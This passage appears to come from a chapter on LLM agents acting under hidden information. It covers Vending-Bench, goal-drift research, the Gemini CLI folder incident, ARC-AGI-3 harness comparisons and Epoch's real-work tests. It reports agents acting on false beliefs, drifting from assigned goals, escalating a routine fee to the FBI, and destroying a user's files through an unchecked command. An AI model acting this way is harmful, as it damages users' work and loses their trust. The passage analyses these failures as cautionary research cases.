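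*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests whether an agent can keep a simple business going. The agent starts with $500 and a simulated vending machine, and pays a $2 daily fee. It orders stock by email, waits for deliveries, fills the machine and sets prices. None of these jobs is difficult, but a run can use more than 20 million tokens.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, ended with an average of about $2,200 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. Its worst run ended below $500. In that run, the agent believed an order had arrived before it had, and sent instructions to stock the machine with the missing goods. It also misremembered the failure condition as ten days without sales, when it was ten days of unpaid fees. It decided to close the business, which the simulation had no way to do. When the daily fee kept coming out of its account, it tried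 to report the charge to the FBI as a crime.

Each step follows from the one before. Stocking the machine would have been right if the goods had arrived, and a continuing charge would have been suspicious if the business had closed. The agent could have avoided the sequence by checking its inventory. The collapse is hard to see in the average because the four good runs outweigh it.

Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between the collapses and the point at which the model's context filled up, so a full context alone does not explain them. An agent that keeps building on a mistaken belief would fit the collapses better, although a handful of runs is too few to show how often that happens.

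In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave agents an explicit goal in a simulated trading environment, then exposed them to pressures towards competing objectives. Every model drifted from its goal to some degree, but the best agent, a scaffolded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to it almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. Drift correlated with a growing tendency to continue patterns already in the context as the context got longer.

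The vending agent was still trying to run its business when it formed a false belief about the delivery. A drifting agent, by contrast, may know every relevant fact but give weight to the wrong objective. One way to tell these failures apart is to show the agent the true state. If that corrects its next action, the fault was in its belief. If only restating the original goal corrects it, the fault was drift. The distinction can blur in practice, since an agent that has lost its instructions in a long transcript has also lost a fact about its task.

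### A failed command and a lost folder

A mistaken belief about the state does more harm when the next action cannot be undone. In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, on a Windows computer. Gupta asked it to rename the folder it was working in and move the contents into a new folder. According to Gupta's account, which Ars Technica reported that month, the files disappeared as follows:

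1. The agent issued a command to create the new folder.
2. The command failed, but the agent proceeded as though it had worked. It did not list the directory to check.
3. It issued a command to move the files into the folder that it believed it had created.
4. Because there was no such folder, Windows treated the destination as a new file name. Each file in turn took that name and replaced the one before it.
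5. The agent looked for the files and could not find them. It told Gupta that it had failed "completely and catastrophically".

Gupta inferred the fourth step from the commands afterwards, so it is the least certain part of the account. The earlier steps are enough to identify the misaligned one. Moving the files was locally plausible and would have been correct if the folder had existed, but checking first would have been better. If the chance that the folder was missing was only 1%, and losing the files would set the user back by the equivalent of 1,000 steps of work, then spending one step to list the directory would avoid an expected loss of ten steps.

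The same habit of acting on an assumption does almost no damage in Coin Collector, where a move through a missing door leaves the agent where it was. Gemini CLI, however, acted on its assumption in an environment that accepted the command and overwrote the evidence. A program could have prevented the loss without any judgement from the model by blocking any move of several files to a destination that was not an existing folder.

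### Discovering the rules of a game

In ALFWorld or on a computer, an agent at least knows roughly how things work. ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games from the organisation ARC Prize, gives the agent neither the rules nor the goal. The agent has to try actions, work out what they do, infer what counts as winning and then plan. In POMDP terms, the rules are part of the hidden state, so early moves are useful largely for the information they provide.

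Early scores on ARC-AGI-3 were close to zero. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. It draws on 160 replays that include the models' reasoning alongside their actions.

OpenAI then examined its later model GPT-5.6 Sol, which spent a long time on each action and made little progress. Unfamiliarity alone was an unlikely explanation, because the same model, working through OpenAI's coding tool Codex, had beaten a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a strategy game released after the model's training data ended. *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, published by OpenAI, attributes much of the confusion to the harness, the program that connects a model to its environment. The harness had discarded all of the model's private reasoning after each move. Without that reasoning, a model can still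 see the game but may no longer have its own conclusions about the rules.

Results for GPT-6 Astra from later in 2026 show how much the harness matters. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses on games that are not fully public. The standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other uses OpenAI's own context-management tools to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compress long conversations.

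| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra nearly solved the benchmark at every level of effort when its context was preserved. The best run in that harness cost about $19,000, compared with about $26,000 for the best run in the standard harness, which kept only notes. Across the games that both harnesses solved, preserving the context used 49% fewer tokens. In the standard harness, the model apparently spent much of its effort rediscovering what it had already worked out.

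In the bottom row, the score rose by 61.5 points even though the model was set to no reasoning effort. If a model at that setting writes no private reasoning, preserving reasoning cannot explain this gain. Access to more of the earlier conversation may account for a good part of the improvement, but the two harnesses differ in more than one respect, and the comparison does not separate the effects of those differences.

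Either way, the notes Astra wrote for itself lost some of the information in its context. Untrained models performed worse for the same reason when ABBEL replaced their histories with written beliefs. ARC Prize describes Astra's notes as a compact shorthand for objects, rules and unfinished plans. One note gives the turn, the player's position, the direction it was facing and that it was carrying nothing. Even notes this precise can leave out something that matters later.

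Astra also needed few actions. About 500 members of the public had played the games, and ARC Prize set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. At maximum effort with its context preserved, Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Once a frontier model has grasped how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected models to need much more exploration than people even when they won.

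The comparison somewhat favours the model. The human players received a fee for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they completed, so they had a reason to save time but little reason to save moves, and could sensibly try a button to see what happened. Still, an agent that took whatever step looked best at the moment could hardly have matched these action counts on games whose rules it had to discover.

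In a separate test that allowed it to run code, Astra built tools for individual games. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it wrote programs for finding routes, for combat and for the patrols' movements, and another to compare its predictions with what it observed. This last program exposes a wrong belief before many more moves depend on it, a check that the vending agent failed to make.

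ARC Prize points out that the games in ARC-AGI-3 are deterministic and have fixed goals. One well-chosen test can therefore settle what a button does. ARC-AGI-3 has little that corresponds to the tiger problem, in which an agent must weigh conflicting growls. Games with an element of chance give some further evidence. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat Slay the Spire, where a player does not know the order of upcoming cards, to winning more than 90% of runs at the basic difficulty.

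### Work that does not announce its mistakes

Games also give the player feedback when something has gone wrong, which ordinary office work often lacks. The research group Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks drawn from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The models had to find the relevant context and use tools, and staff graded the results by the standard they apply to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the October round, each with an average of 65%.

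The following month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that, among newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of many benchmarks. No model met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor in analysing a data centre.

The faults in the research tasks are more informative than the averages. Models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. Relying on a first attempt is a form of commitment. A draft that answers the request and reads well is locally plausible, and handing it in finishes the task at once. Looking for a better idea, or checking whether the draft has identified the right main result, helps only later.

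A model that submits a draft it rates as weak needs a different remedy from one that fails to detect the weakness. Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work, which suggests the second problem. If a model rates its first draft as the best available, more time to revise will not help much, and neither will a check by the same model.

Epoch's tasks are few and come from one organisation. A rubric score, like a success rate, also combines the effects of several causes. An agent may lose marks because it never found a relevant document, because it misjudged what it found, or because it writes less well than Epoch's staff. The tests therefore do not isolate the effect of hidden information as a game or a simulated house can. They do show weaknesses in models that can already discover the rules of an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than most people.
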